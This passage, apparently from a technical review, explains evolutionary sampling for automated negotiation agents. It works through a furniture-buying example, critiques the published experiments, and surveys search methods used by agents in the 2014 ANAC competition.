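The furniture seller's opening offers suggest that it wants to sell table 1. The buyer's agent can do little with this clue if it has only its 16 stored offers, because none of the three worth 0.81 to the buyer includes that table. To use the clue, the agent has to evaluate new offers.

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues sample new offers regularly during the negotiation, a step they call evolutionary sampling. Each time the agent receives offers, it mixes their values with values from its own stored offers. Agents normally send offers that are good for themselves, so the received offers show where some of the opponent's good deals lie, while the stored offers show where some of the agent's own lie. An offer that combines the two may suit both sides, so the agent uses its remaining evaluations on such combinations instead of on the rest of the space.

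### Earlier genetic negotiators

Sánchez Anguix (2013), in *Complex Negotiations in Multi-Agent Systems*, reviews earlier uses of genetic algorithms in negotiation and finds that most researchers evolved strategies, not offers. These researchers tested a population of strategies against various opponents and used the most successful as parents of the next population. This takes many practice negotiations, but a visitor's agent at the trade fair may meet each vendor only once.

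In *Agent behaviors in virtual negotiation environments* (Krovi, Graesser and Pracht, 1999), agents evolve their offers during the negotiation. After every round, each agent starts a new genetic algorithm from 100 offers: the opponent's last offer, the nine best from its own previous search and 90 random ones. After 60 generations, it sends the fittest offer. If each generation needs 100 new evaluations, the search needs 6,000 per round. The trade-fair phone could do this in about 0.12 seconds, but the haulage firm, which needs a second per evaluation, would take 100 minutes.

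In Krovi and colleagues' model, an offer's fitness can depend on the opponent's utility as well as the agent's own. The agents do not know the opponent's preferences, so they presumably estimate the opponent's utility.

*A genetic agent-based negotiation system* (Choi, Liu and Chan, 2001) describes agents that learn the opponent's preferences from its past counter-offers using stochastic approximation, which adjusts an estimate a little after each observation. "Level-0" agents pursue only their own interest, while "level-1" agents also consider the opponent's utility. According to Sánchez Anguix, these agents run a genetic algorithm in every round too, and adapt its mutation rate so that the search does not suddenly leave a good region. Lau instead included the distance from the opponent's last offer in each offer's fitness.

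Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues object that Krovi and colleagues' search may take too much computation when there are many issues. They also doubt that this method or Choi and colleagues' method could handle interdependent issues, because both teams designed for linear utility functions. Sánchez-Anguix's thesis describes Choi and colleagues' functions as multiplicative, but this hardly weakens the objection, because if utility is a product of separate positive scores, the best value for each issue still doesn't depend on the values of the others.

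Researchers continue to propose genetic algorithms for sampling new offers. The survey by Pittl and colleagues includes some for cloud-service negotiation, with each member of the population representing a possible counter-offer.

### Crossing the opponent's offers with one's own

Evolutionary sampling uses crossover and mutation but does not run a full genetic algorithm in each round. After rejecting a batch of offers and lowering its target, the agent takes these steps:

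1. For each received offer, it finds the M closest stored offers at its current target utility.
2. It crosses the received offer with each of these M offers n_cross times. Each crossing makes one child, which takes at least one value from each parent. The agent randomly chooses how many values come from the received offer, and which ones.
3. It mutates each child n_mut times. In the main experiments, every issue has a 30 per cent chance of getting a new random value.
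4. It also mutates each received offer n_mut times.
5. It adds all the new offers to a second pool, apart from the stored list, and skips any that the pool already contains.

With three issues, a crossing has six equally likely results. The table shows them for the seller's offer (8, 1, 1) and the buyer's stored offer (1, 2, 5).

| Values taken from the seller's offer | Child | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
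|---|---|---|---|
| Price | (8, 2, 5) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Chair | (1, 1, 5) | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Table | (1, 2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Price and chair | (8, 1, 5) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Price and table | (8, 2, 1) | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Chair and table | (1, 1, 1) | 0.81 | 0.69 |

A third of the crossings produce (1, 2, 1) or (1, 1, 1), the two best offers for the seller at that level of the buyer's utility. The buyer makes four crossings in round 2 that can produce one of these offers, so it has about an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one. If it instead drew 28 offers at random, the most it can make in one round of evolutionary sampling, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

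The agent takes parents from its current utility level because the children of much better offers may still be too good for it to send, and the children of much worse offers may not be usable until late in the negotiation. It chooses the closest parents because mixing two very different offers may produce one that is poor for both sides.

The agent keeps low-utility children because it will concede later. These children also contain some of the opponent's values, so the opponent may find them more acceptable than other offers with the same utility to the agent. Storing the offers takes little memory. With six issues and at most 312 new offers per round, ten rounds take less than 90 kB at four bytes per number.

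The new offers never become parents, so each round produces only one generation of crossings. The search can build on a successful new offer only if the opponent replies with a similar offer.

The agent chooses its next batch from the offers at its target utility in both pools. A parameter, p_pevo, sets the share that should come from the new pool. Sánchez Anguix's thesis rounds the resulting number of offers up, so with k = 3 and a share of 50 per cent, two offers come from the new pool and one from the stored list. Within each pool, the agent picks the offers closest to any offer in the opponent's last batch. If the new pool has too few offers at the target utility, the agent takes the rest from the stored list.

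### The number of evaluations per round

Each received offer leads to M × n_cross crossings. Each child of a crossing then has n_mut mutations, and the received offer itself has another n_mut. With k received offers, the total per round is

kM·n_cross(1 + n_mut) + k·n_mut.

The main experiments use k = 3, M = 5 and n_cross = n_mut = 4. That gives 60 crossings, 240 mutations of their children and 12 mutations of the received offers, or 312 in all. The phone could evaluate these in about six milliseconds, and the haulage firm in just over five minutes.

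Krovi and colleagues use 6,000 evaluations per round, about 19 times as many. But this comparison leaves out self-sampling, which takes about 13,000 evaluations before the negotiation starts. If the agent builds its stored list for only one negotiation, evolutionary sampling requires fewer evaluations in total only from the third round. An agent that uses the same list with several vendors reaches that point sooner.

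The formula gives a maximum because the initiator has no offers to cross in its first turn, some operations repeat earlier results, and the agent may receive fewer than k offers or have fewer than M suitable parents. This maximum grows in proportion to k, reaching 728 for k = 7. Doubling both operator counts from four to eight raises it from 312 to 1,104, because each additional child has its own mutations.

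The formula does not include the number of issues, so an agent evaluates the same number of offers per round with seven issues as with four. However, 312 offers are 3 per cent of a space of 10^4 offers and only 0.003 per cent of a space of 10^7.

### The furniture negotiation, round by round

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues follow the furniture negotiation from the buyer's side, with k, M and both operator counts set to 2. The buyer sends offers from the new pool whenever it can.

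| Round | Sender | Offers (price, chair, table) | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | (1, 1, 6), (0, 1, 6) | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.36, 0.26 |
| 1 | Seller | (8, 1, 1), (9, 1, 1) | 0.19, 0.19 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | Buyer | (1, 2, 5), (0, 1, 5) | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.26, 0.15 |
| 2 | Seller | (6, 1, 1), (9, 4, 1) | 0.34, 0.19 | 0.90, 0.92 |
| 3 | Buyer | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.69, 0.54 |
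| 3 | Seller | (4, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | Buyer | (1, 1, 7) | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Seller | (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.69, 0.69 |

In round 1, the buyer has received nothing yet, so it sends its two best stored offers.

In round 2, the buyer's target range is 0.85 to 0.95. Of the nine stored offers in that range, (1, 2, 5) and (0, 1, 5) are closest to both of the seller's offers, so they become the parents. Crossover and mutation add 16 different offers to the new pool. The best of them are worth 0.81, which is below the target range, so the buyer sends the two parents.

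The target range in round 3 is 0.75 to 0.85. The buyer crosses the seller's latest offers with (1, 3, 0) and (1, 5, 0), which adds 15 offers to the pool. The pool now contains seven offers worth 0.81, five of them with table 1. The buyer sends the two closest to (6, 1, 1). One of these, (1, 1, 1), is available only because the buyer kept it from round 2, when it could not use it.

Without the new pool, the buyer would have sent (1, 3, 0) and (1, 5, 0), worth 0.46 and 0.49 to the seller. Evolutionary sampling raises the value of the best offer the seller receives to 0.69, and the buyer loses no utility.

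Round 4 shows a weakness in how the buyer finds new offers. Its range is now 0.65 to 0.75, and its stored list has no offers in that range. Under the published algorithm, this leaves no parents for crossover, so the buyer can only mutate the offer it has just received. It sends a single offer, (1, 1, 7), a mutation from round 2. This is worse for both sides than (1, 1, 1), which the buyer sent a round earlier. The seller would have accepted (1, 1, 1) if the buyer had repeated it, because the seller's own next offers could be worth as little as 0.65 to the seller.

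The seller then proposes (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and the buyer accepts the second. Evolutionary sampling had found an equally good deal two rounds earlier, but the trace does not show how the seller found (1, 2, 1). Using offers from the new pool as parents would help fill gaps in the stored list. The agent could also repeat an earlier offer when its new ones are much farther from the opponent's.

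#### Why the seller refuses (1, 1, 1) in round 3

The seller's refusal in round 3 seems to break the acceptance rule, which uses U(t + 1) as the threshold. If t is the round number, the seller should use its round-4 range, 0.65 to 0.75. The offer, at 0.69, is below the middle of that range but above the lower end. In the trace, the buyer compares offers with the lower end, and by that standard the seller should accept.

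The refusal follows from the order of steps in the pseudocode. An agent tests the offers it has received, then adds one to t and prepares its next batch, so t is the number of batches it has already sent. The seller moves second and has sent only two batches when the buyer's third arrives, so it applies its round-3 target, which starts at 0.75. The buyer has sent three batches when it receives (4, 1, 1), and correctly compares that offer with 0.65.

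The delay changes neither agent's utility in this case, because each agent values (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) equally. But using the round number for both agents would disadvantage the second mover, which would accept offers up to 0.1 below the level it was about to ask for.

#### Checking the Nash point

A calculation confirms that the deal is a Nash point. Price affects both agents' points separately from the furniture, so we can discard any price level or furniture pair that is no better for either side than another. This leaves four price choices and three kinds of furniture pair. The table gives the product of the buyer's and seller's raw points for each combination.

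| Price level | Chair 1 or 2, table 6 | Chair 8 or 9, table 4 | Chair 1 or 2, table 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 × 70 = 11,200 | 150 × 80 = 12,000 | 130 × 135 = 17,550 |
| 4 | 110 × 95 = 10,450 | 100 × 105 = 10,500 | 80 × 160 = 12,800 |
| 6 or 7 | 85 × 110 = 9,350 | 75 × 120 = 9,000 | 55 × 175 = 9,625 |
| 8 or 9 | 60 × 130 = 7,800 | 50 × 140 = 7,000 | 30 × 195 = 5,850 |

The maximum is 17,550, and only (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) reach it. Dividing each agent's points by that agent's maximum scales every product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

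### Learning without a model of the opponent

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues describe evolutionary sampling as an implicit way of learning the opponent's preferences. The seller's offers influence which offers the buyer's agent evaluates, but the agent never estimates how much the seller values table 1 or records that the seller seems to like it. Each issue in a child has a 50 per cent chance of taking the seller's value, so values that the seller repeats become common in the new pool. After round 3, table 1 appears in 13 of the buyer's 31 new offers, compared with one of its 16 stored offers and a tenth of all possible offers.

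Crossover copies the seller's high prices just as readily. Fifteen of the 31 new offers have price level 6 or above, and no offer at those prices can be worth more than 0.53 to the buyer. The agent must evaluate the new offers to find out which of the opponent's values it can adopt without losing too much utility.

An explicit model would record what the opponent seems to want. Sánchez Anguix's thesis describes one by Hindriks and colleagues that assumes additive utilities. Each hypothesis in the model combines a ranking of the issues with a shape for each issue's scores, and Bayesian learning updates the probability of each hypothesis as offers arrive. Ten issues have about 3.6 million possible rankings, so Hindriks and colleagues also developed a version with fewer hypotheses. Allowing for interdependent issues would add many more.

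Even counting the values in the seller's offers would have helped the furniture buyer. By round 3, it had received four offers, all with table 1. It still included (1, 1, 0) in its next batch, because table 0 is numerically next to table 1. The new pool also contained (1, 3, 1), which is worth the same to the buyer as (1, 1, 0) and would have given the seller 0.62 instead of 0.54. The agent also does not learn from rejections, so it does not avoid offers similar to those the seller has refused in earlier rounds.

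In Sánchez Anguix's MSc thesis, the choice between implicit and explicit learning depends on how often the agents meet. An explicit model is useful if the same opponent returns, because the agent can start from what it learned before. If agents meet only once or twice, or their preferences keep changing, the model may be out of date before the agent can benefit from it. *An evolutionary learning approach for adaptive negotiation agents* also lists volatile preferences among the difficulties of real negotiations. Most meetings at the fair are probably brief and unrepeated, which favours the implicit method.

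The boundary is not always clear. The MSc thesis classifies Choi and colleagues' system as implicit, although the system estimates how important each issue is to the opponent.

### When crossing two good offers destroys both

Crossover suits the furniture buyer because the seller's utility function is additive. A child offer that inherits table 1 still gives the seller 90 points for the table, whatever its values for the other issues.

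The seller's agent would have a harder time if it used the same method. Suppose it crosses the buyer's offer (1, 2, 5) with its own offer (7, 9, 1). The buyer's offer earns the buyer 50 points because chair 2 goes well with table 5. Of the six children, only (7, 2, 5) keeps that pair. Two others combine chair 2 with table 1, which earns the buyer 30 points, and the remaining three earn the buyer nothing for the furniture. The seller's agent can measure how each child affects its own utility, but it cannot tell that most of them break up the buyer's matching set.

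The risk grows with the number of issues that have to fit together. If m of N issues are linked, the chance that a child takes all m values from the opponent's offer is

(N − m) / ((N − 1)(m + 1)).

For the chair and table, N = 3 and m = 2, so the formula gives one in six. The next table applies the formula to seven issues and compares crossover with the other two operations, using the 30 per cent mutation rate and counting every mutated value as a change.

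| Linked issues | Child of a crossing | Mutated child | Mutated received offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| 2 | 28% | 14% | 49% |
| 4 | 10% | 2% | 24% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Offers made per round | 60 | 240 | 12 |

Of the three operations, mutating the received offer directly changes it the least, but it accounts for only 12 of the 312 evaluations. It also doesn't move the offer towards the agent's own good deals, so most of the resulting offers will have low utility for the agent early in the negotiation.

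These percentages are too low for weighted constraints, which accept a range of values. A child can satisfy a constraint if the values from the other parent also fall within the constraint's ranges. If each of those values has a 40 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that a child satisfies a four-issue constraint rises from 10 to 27 per cent. The chance is higher still when the parents are similar, which is a good reason to cross each received offer with the closest stored ones. Early in a negotiation, however, even the closest stored offer may be far from anything the opponent has sent.

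## What the experiments with limited sampling measured

The furniture negotiation shows how evolutionary sampling works in one small case. To find out how well it works more generally, Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues ran four experiments on randomly generated negotiations and a fifth on a phone, and published them in *Information Sciences* in 2013. Sánchez-Anguix's PhD thesis, from the same year, reports the same experiments with a few qualifications that the article lacks.

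### The agents and the test negotiations

The experiments compare three kinds of agent. The full-access agent uses Lai and colleagues' strategy and has a complete list of its offers and their utilities. The self-sampling agent has only a list of offers it prepared before the negotiation, and it sends those closest to the opponent's. The evolutionary agent starts with a shorter list and adds new offers in every round. The self-sampling agent was given a longer starting list so that it would store the same number of offers as the evolutionary agent.

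The negotiations had four to seven issues with ten values each, and the agents' utility functions consisted of random weighted constraints, five per issue. For each number of issues, the researchers generated 100 negotiation cases and ran each case 30 times, since chance affects what the agents find. Both agents used the same strategy, conceded linearly and had a deadline of ten rounds.

The reservation utility was zero, so an agent near its deadline would accept almost any offer. The researchers chose zero to make a deal very likely. The experiments can therefore compare the quality of the deals, but they can't show how often an agent with a short list would miss the only deals that both owners would accept.

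### Distance from the frontier and from the Nash point

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues recorded three results for each negotiation: the number of rounds, the distance from the deal to the nearest point on the Pareto frontier, and the distance from the deal to the Nash point. Both distances are Euclidean. If the agents' utilities for a deal are u₁ and u₂, and their utilities at the reference point are v₁ and v₂, the distance is

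√((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)²).

Three possible deals from the furniture case show why both distances are useful.

| Deal (price, chair, table) | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Distance to the frontier | Distance to the Nash point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 6) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1, 7) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The last two deals are equally far from the Nash point, but (1, 1, 6) is efficient though lopsided, while (1, 1, 7) is worse for both sides than (1, 2, 1). Neither distance shows which agent lost out, and the researchers do not report the two agents' utilities separately.

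### Results with four to seven issues

In the first experiment, each agent could send three offers per turn. The evolutionary agent started with 128 stored offers, and whenever it had generated enough new ones, it sent only those.

The self-sampling agent did worst on all three measures and fell further behind as the number of issues grew. The article reports that the evolutionary agent's results were statistically equal to the full-access agent's. Sánchez Anguix's thesis corrects this for seven issues, where the difference was significant, and concludes that larger spaces need more sampling.

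With six issues, the evolutionary agent stored an estimated average of 1,510 offers, or 0.15 per cent of the million available. The researchers calculated this by multiplying the average number of rounds by 312, the most new offers the agent can generate per round, and adding the 128 it started with. The true average is therefore probably somewhat lower.

An agent could match the full-access agent without reaching the Nash point. In the published charts for six issues, the average distance to the Nash point is about 0.2 or more for all three agents. At a distance of 0.2, for example, each side could get 0.14 less utility than at the Nash point.

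The researchers attribute the evolutionary agent's advantage to its use of the opponent's offers. That is plausible, but some of the advantage may come from having more offers at the utility levels to which the agents concede. The evolutionary agent keeps every new offer, including the mediocre ones, whereas its rival's self-sampling can leave gaps at those levels. With six issues, the average negotiation ended in the fourth or fifth round, when the agents were asking for a utility of about 0.6 to 0.7.

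One way to separate the two explanations would be to add an agent that stores the same number of offers, spread over all utility levels, but uses nothing from the opponent. Another useful test would be to switch off crossover or mutation, because the current experiments cannot show whether crossing the two sides' offers matters more than randomly changing the opponent's.

### Choosing between old and new offers

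In the second experiment, the evolutionary agent took one, two or all three of the offers in each batch from the new pool, and the rest from its original list.

The number of new offers sent made little difference. According to Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues, the opponent usually accepted the new offer closest to its own last offers, and all three versions of the agent send that offer. Occasionally the opponent preferred the second- or third-closest, so sending three new offers brought an improvement that the thesis describes as small but statistically significant.

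An agent designer can therefore set this share without much tuning, at least for functions like these. The result also suggests that most of the benefit comes from a single well-chosen offer per turn.

### How many stored offers self-sampling needs

Another experiment measured how much longer the self-sampling agent's list must be for it to catch up with the evolutionary agent. In negotiations with six issues and three offers per turn, the researchers repeatedly doubled the evolutionary agent's starting list, from 128 to 4,096 offers. They lengthened the self-sampling agent's list to match the evolutionary agent's total.

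The evolutionary agent's results stayed nearly constant as a longer starting list raised its total from 1,510 to 5,506 stored offers. Subtracting the starting list from each total and dividing by 312 gives an average of 4.4 to 4.5 rounds in every version.

The self-sampling agent improved, and its deals were about as good as the evolutionary agent's once it had 5,506 offers. The evolutionary agent did equally well with 1,510, so the researchers conclude that self-sampling alone needs 3.64 times as many offers.

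This ratio could be anywhere between 2.3 and 3.6, because the self-sampling agent may have caught up at any list length between 3,461 and 5,506 offers, the two longest tested. The ratio also applies only to six issues and three offers per turn. The first experiment suggests that it would be higher with seven issues, where self-sampling fell further behind.

The difference in deal quality was moderate even with the shortest list. In the charts for this experiment, all the average distances to the Nash point are between 0.18 and 0.30, and all the average distances to the frontier are between 0.06 and 0.15. The evolutionary agent's lead was therefore at most 0.12 in distance to the Nash point and 0.09 in distance to the frontier.

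### What extra offers per turn gain

The researchers also varied k, the maximum number of offers per turn, using six issues and a starting list of 256 offers. They report the average number of stored offers for each k. An agent generates up to 104k new offers per round, so the average number of rounds must be

(stored offers − 256) / 104k.

| Offers per turn (k) | Average stored offers | New offers per round | Implied rounds | Offers sent by each agent, at most |
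|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 773 | 104 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1,653 | 312 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 5 | 2,497 | 520 | 4.3 | 22 |
| 7 | 3,357 | 728 | 4.3 | 30 |

Going from one offer to three saves about half a round, and going from three to seven saves only another fifth of a round. Each agent lowers its target by 0.1 per round, so when they agree half a round sooner, both targets are about 0.05 higher.

All three kinds of agent also reached deals closer to the frontier and the Nash point as k increased. For the two agents with limited lists, a higher k meant both more stored offers and more proposals, making it hard to tell which helped. The full-access agent had the same million offers throughout and still improved, so sending more proposals must be useful in itself.

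These figures only partly support the researchers' expectation that larger batches would save bandwidth. With seven offers per turn, the agents need about 14 per cent fewer turns than with one, but they send up to six times as many offers. Larger batches therefore save bandwidth only if each message has a large fixed overhead. Three offers per turn still seems a sensible compromise, since it achieves most of the reduction in turns.

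### Memory on a device with several negotiations

At four bytes per issue value, the evolutionary agent's 1,510 six-issue offers take 35 KB and the self-sampling agent's 5,506 take 129 KB. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues multiply these figures by the number of simultaneous negotiations, so for ten negotiations the evolutionary agent needs 350 KB and the self-sampling agent 1,290 KB.

Multiplying memory by the number of vendors overstates what the self-sampling agent needs, because it can use one copy of its list with every vendor. The evolutionary agent can also reuse its 3 KB starting list of 128 offers with every vendor, but it needs a separate pool of about 32 KB for each one.

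| Simultaneous negotiations | Evolutionary agent | Self-sampling agent with one shared list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 KB | 129 KB |
| 3 | 100 KB | 129 KB |
| 5 | 165 KB | 129 KB |
| 10 | 327 KB | 129 KB |

With a shared list, the self-sampling agent uses less memory from the fourth negotiation onwards. The phone in the experiments could easily handle any of these amounts, but the savings would matter on much smaller devices, such as those with only a few megabytes of storage, which the researchers also mention.

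### Time on a phone

For the fifth experiment, the researchers installed the evolutionary agent on an HTC Desire, a smartphone from 2010, and had it bargain with an agent on a PC. They ran 30 negotiations with five issues and three offers per turn.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling, before the negotiation | 0.264 seconds |
| Decisions during the negotiation | 0.358 seconds |
| Sending offers and waiting for replies | 0.415 seconds |
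| Whole negotiation, without self-sampling | 0.773 seconds |

The first negotiation therefore takes just over a second, including self-sampling. Later ones take about three-quarters of a second if the owner's preferences stay the same. The agent spends more than half of that time on messages and waiting, and the researchers point out that it could use the idle time to bargain with other vendors.

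Computing utilities seems to account for only a small part of the decision time. The phone can perform an estimated 50,000 evaluations a second, so it could evaluate all the new offers from a typical negotiation in about 0.03 seconds. The agent probably spends most of the remaining time comparing distances and checking the pool for duplicates, so computing utility faster would do little to speed it up.

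The researchers timed only the evolutionary agent, so the experiment shows that the method was practical on a phone of that period, but not that it was faster than the alternatives.

### Equal storage and unequal computation

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues say the evolutionary and self-sampling agents use the same amount of computation when they store the same number of offers. But self-sampling evaluates about 100 offers for each one it keeps, so a longer list takes much more work to prepare.

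The published settings allow an estimate of the difference for six issues. The last two columns below give the time for the evaluations alone, first at the phone's estimated speed and then for an agent that takes one second per evaluation.

| Agent | Stored offers | Evaluations | Time on the phone | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 1,510 | 14,400 | 0.3 seconds | 4 hours |
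| Self-sampling, same storage | 1,510 | 154,000 | 3 seconds | 1.8 days |
| Self-sampling, similar deals | 5,506 | 562,000 | 11 seconds | 6.5 days |
| Full access | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 seconds | 11.6 days |

The evolutionary agent got better deals than the self-sampling agent with about a tenth of the evaluations. To get deals of similar quality, the self-sampling agent needed about 39 times as many evaluations, whereas the researchers report a factor of only 3.64 for storage. The evaluation counts therefore support their main conclusion more strongly than the storage figures they used.

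The comparison may still be biased against self-sampling, because the researchers ran the search for 100 generations regardless of the list's length, and a large population might have found equally useful offers in fewer. An agent that makes half a million evaluations in a space of a million offers might as well evaluate them all. It could then choose which to store, including some at every utility level.

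Full enumeration was possible in every space the researchers tested. With four issues, checking every offer would take less work than self-sampling, and storing them all would take about 160 KB. With six issues, the full list would take 24 MB, and the phone could prepare it in about 20 seconds. For a visitor whose preferences stay the same all day, that is little time and storage to use for full access.

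Enumeration first becomes a real burden on this phone at seven issues, where it would take more than three minutes and the list would fill about half of the phone's memory. Seven issues is also the only size at which the thesis reports that the evolutionary agent did significantly worse than an agent with full access, so the tests support the method least where it starts to be needed.

The experiments stopped at seven because the full-access agent needs a complete list of offers, and finding the exact frontier and Nash point for random constraints may also require checking every offer. In much larger spaces, where this is impractical, researchers have to judge the deals in some other way.

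### What statistical equality with full access means

Two methods may perform differently even when a test finds no significant difference between them. Sánchez Anguix's thesis treats two averages as different if their 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap, which is a strict test. If the averages are independent and have equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are about 3.9 standard errors apart. The usual direct test of the difference would find it significant at about 2.8. Some of the results that the researchers call equal could therefore differ significantly under the direct test.

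To show that the methods are equivalent, the researchers would have had to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. For example, they could have chosen a margin of 0.02 in distance to the Nash point and checked whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lay within it. Comparing the agents case by case would also have helped, because some random cases are harder than others for every agent.

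The repeated runs, by contrast, could make differences look more certain than they are. The 3,000 negotiations for each number of issues come from only 100 pairs of utility functions, so they are not 3,000 independent results. If the researchers treated them as independent, their confidence intervals are too narrow, which could affect the significant result at seven issues.

In the first experiment, the average differences appear small up to six issues, and the same pattern holds when k changes. This suggests that the evolutionary agent came close to full-access performance in these spaces, but the evidence does not support the claim that nothing was lost.

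### The limits of the full-access agent

The agent with full access to its own offers, which Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues call the ideal case, did not always perform best. With five or seven offers per turn, the evolutionary agent did slightly better, even though it had access to far fewer of its own offers. The researchers do not consider the difference large enough to matter.

The two agents also choose their offers by different rules. Lai and colleagues' rule clusters a batch around a single offer, whereas the evolutionary agent's rule can spread the batch out. Spreading may work better with larger batches. A full-access agent that used the evolutionary agent's rule would be a fairer benchmark, because the two agents would then differ only in how many offers they have access to.

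Full access also cannot correct the weaknesses of the closest-offer rule. In Lopez-Carmona and colleagues' tests of the rule, agents made one offer per turn on continuous issues and could fail to agree, because they had reservation utilities of 0.1 to 0.3 and deadlines of 10 to 20 turns. When both agents' utilities rose or fell steadily with each issue, they always reached a deal, even with 20 issues. The results were very different when the researchers built each utility function from 50 randomly placed peaks.

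| Issues | Failures with wide peaks | Distance to the frontier | Failures with narrow peaks | Distance to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.18 | 28% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.46 | 96% | not reported |
| 20 | 100% | not reported | 100% | not reported |

These agents did not have a complete list of offers and used a numerical search to find the closest one. Some of the failures may have occurred because the search missed that offer, but the rule itself probably contributed too. On functions like these, an agent could match the full-access agent and still reach poor deals or no deal.

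Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues designed their method to work with any utility function, but they tested it only with functions built from weighted constraints, which were probably easier for the rule.

### Opponents that bargain differently

Every negotiation in the experiments was between two agents with the same strategy, deadline and linear concession schedule. This suits the method well because each agent's offers move towards the other's, so both keep receiving new and useful values to cross with their own.

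An opponent that repeats its favourite offer would provide much less information. One that concedes late would make the negotiation longer and give the evolutionary agent more rounds to sample in. Over ten rounds with three offers per turn, the agent could store up to 3,248 offers instead of 1,510. Many of the extra offers might be of little use, because the opponent's offers would hardly change until the end.

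Tests between identical agents also cannot show whether an owner would benefit from choosing the evolutionary agent when the other side uses a different one. In round 3 of the furniture negotiation, for example, the buyer's new offers were better for the seller but worth no more to the buyer, whose main gain would be an earlier deal. A vendor with a self-sampling agent might therefore profit from visitors' better agents without installing one.

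Aydoğan and colleagues found that agents' performance in a 2014 negotiation competition depended strongly on their opponents and the scenarios. An agent called DoNA came second in the competition, but all the others outperformed it in a later experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios.

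## Negotiation in spaces of up to 10^50 outcomes

Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues stopped at ten million outcomes because their benchmark agent needed a complete list of its offers. The 2014 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) used spaces of 10^10 to 10^50 outcomes. Without a full-access agent as a benchmark, the organisers compared the entrants with one another.

### The 2014 competition

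ANAC is a yearly contest in which research teams submit negotiating programs. Its earlier editions used additive utility functions and fairly small outcome spaces. For 2014, the organisers switched to weighted constraints and hid them from the agents, as Aydoğan and colleagues describe. An agent could call a function that returned the utility of one offer, but it could not see the constraints or which issues they linked.

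The twelve scenarios had 10, 30 or 50 issues with ten possible values each. Each size had four versions, with or without a reservation utility of 0.75 and with or without a discount factor of 0.5, which made later deals worth less.

The agents sent one offer per turn and had three minutes per negotiation, with no fixed number of rounds, so the longer an agent spent searching, the fewer offers it could exchange. An agent that evaluated a million offers a second for the full three minutes would cover 1.8 per cent of the smallest space and a fraction of about 2 × 10^-22 of a 30-issue space.

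Teams from 13 institutions submitted 21 agents, and the organisers disqualified two whose code did not run correctly. A full tournament among the other 19 could have taken 1,026 hours, so the organisers split them into three pools and chose ten finalists. In the final, every pair of agents negotiated in both roles in all twelve scenarios, five times each, for a total of 5,400 negotiations.

### How the finalists searched

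Several finalists used simulated annealing, which changes one offer step by step. It always accepts a change that raises the utility, and it accepts a change that lowers the utility with probability

exp(−loss / temperature).

The temperature starts high and falls during the search. To escape from the local optimum at (1, 7, 3), the furniture buyer's search can first change the chair to model 1, which lowers the utility by 0.125, and then change to table 6, which gives the maximum. At a temperature of 0.1, the search accepts the first change with a probability of 29 per cent. At 0.02, the probability is only 0.2 per cent, so by then the search mostly moves to outcomes with higher utility.

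AgentM, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, used simulated annealing to look for offers that suited both sides. It counted how often the opponent had asked for each value of each issue, and also considered its own best offer, the best offer it had received and the opponent's most frequent offer. AgentM thus used the opponent's offers to decide where to search, as does the evolutionary sampling of Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues.

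Counting values one issue at a time can mislead an agent when the opponent's issues are interdependent. Suppose the furniture buyer has sent (1, 1, 5), (1, 1, 6), (1, 7, 3) and (1, 8, 3), all worth at least 0.94 to it. Chair 1 and table 3 are the most frequent values for their issues, but the offer that combines them, (1, 1, 3), is worth only 0.81. Two other finalists, AgentYK and kGAgent, also counted combinations of values. This addresses the problem but requires more offers.

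WhaleAgent, also from Nagoya, began by sending only offers worth more than 0.9 to itself. It looked for them by hill climbing, which accepts only improvements, and switched to simulated annealing from a random starting point if that failed. It lowered its demands as time passed and would accept almost anything at the end.

Gangster, by Dave de Jonge, used genetic algorithms. It ran a global search, kept the ten offers with the highest utility, and then ran a local search in a similar way. It measured the distance between offers by the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the differences over all issues. It then proposed the best candidate from the current round or any earlier one, so it could still use an offer it had found too early.

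DoNA, from two Israeli universities, put less effort into search. It placed each scenario in a three-by-three grid by reservation utility and discount factor, and each cell had a preset bargaining strategy. It randomly sampled offers to help set the lowest utility it would accept.

Group2Agent, from Delft, improved an offer one issue at a time using greedy coordinate descent, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of issues. Its developers reported an average combined utility of 1.79 in 25 tests, 0.03 below the optimum, although the method found the optimum only three times. Searching one issue at a time can evidently do well on some interdependent functions, provided the local optima where it stops are nearly as good as the best offer.

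### The final ranking

The organisers ranked each finalist by its own average utility and by the average combined utility of both agents, often called social welfare. The table lists the top seven finalists by their own utility.

| Agent | Main search method | Own utility | Combined utility | Rank by combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentM | Simulated annealing | 0.755 | 1.645 | 1 |
| DoNA | Random sampling | 0.742 | 1.474 | 8 |
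| Gangster | Genetic algorithms | 0.741 | 1.627 | 2 |
| WhaleAgent | Hill climbing, simulated annealing | 0.711 | 1.603 | 4 |
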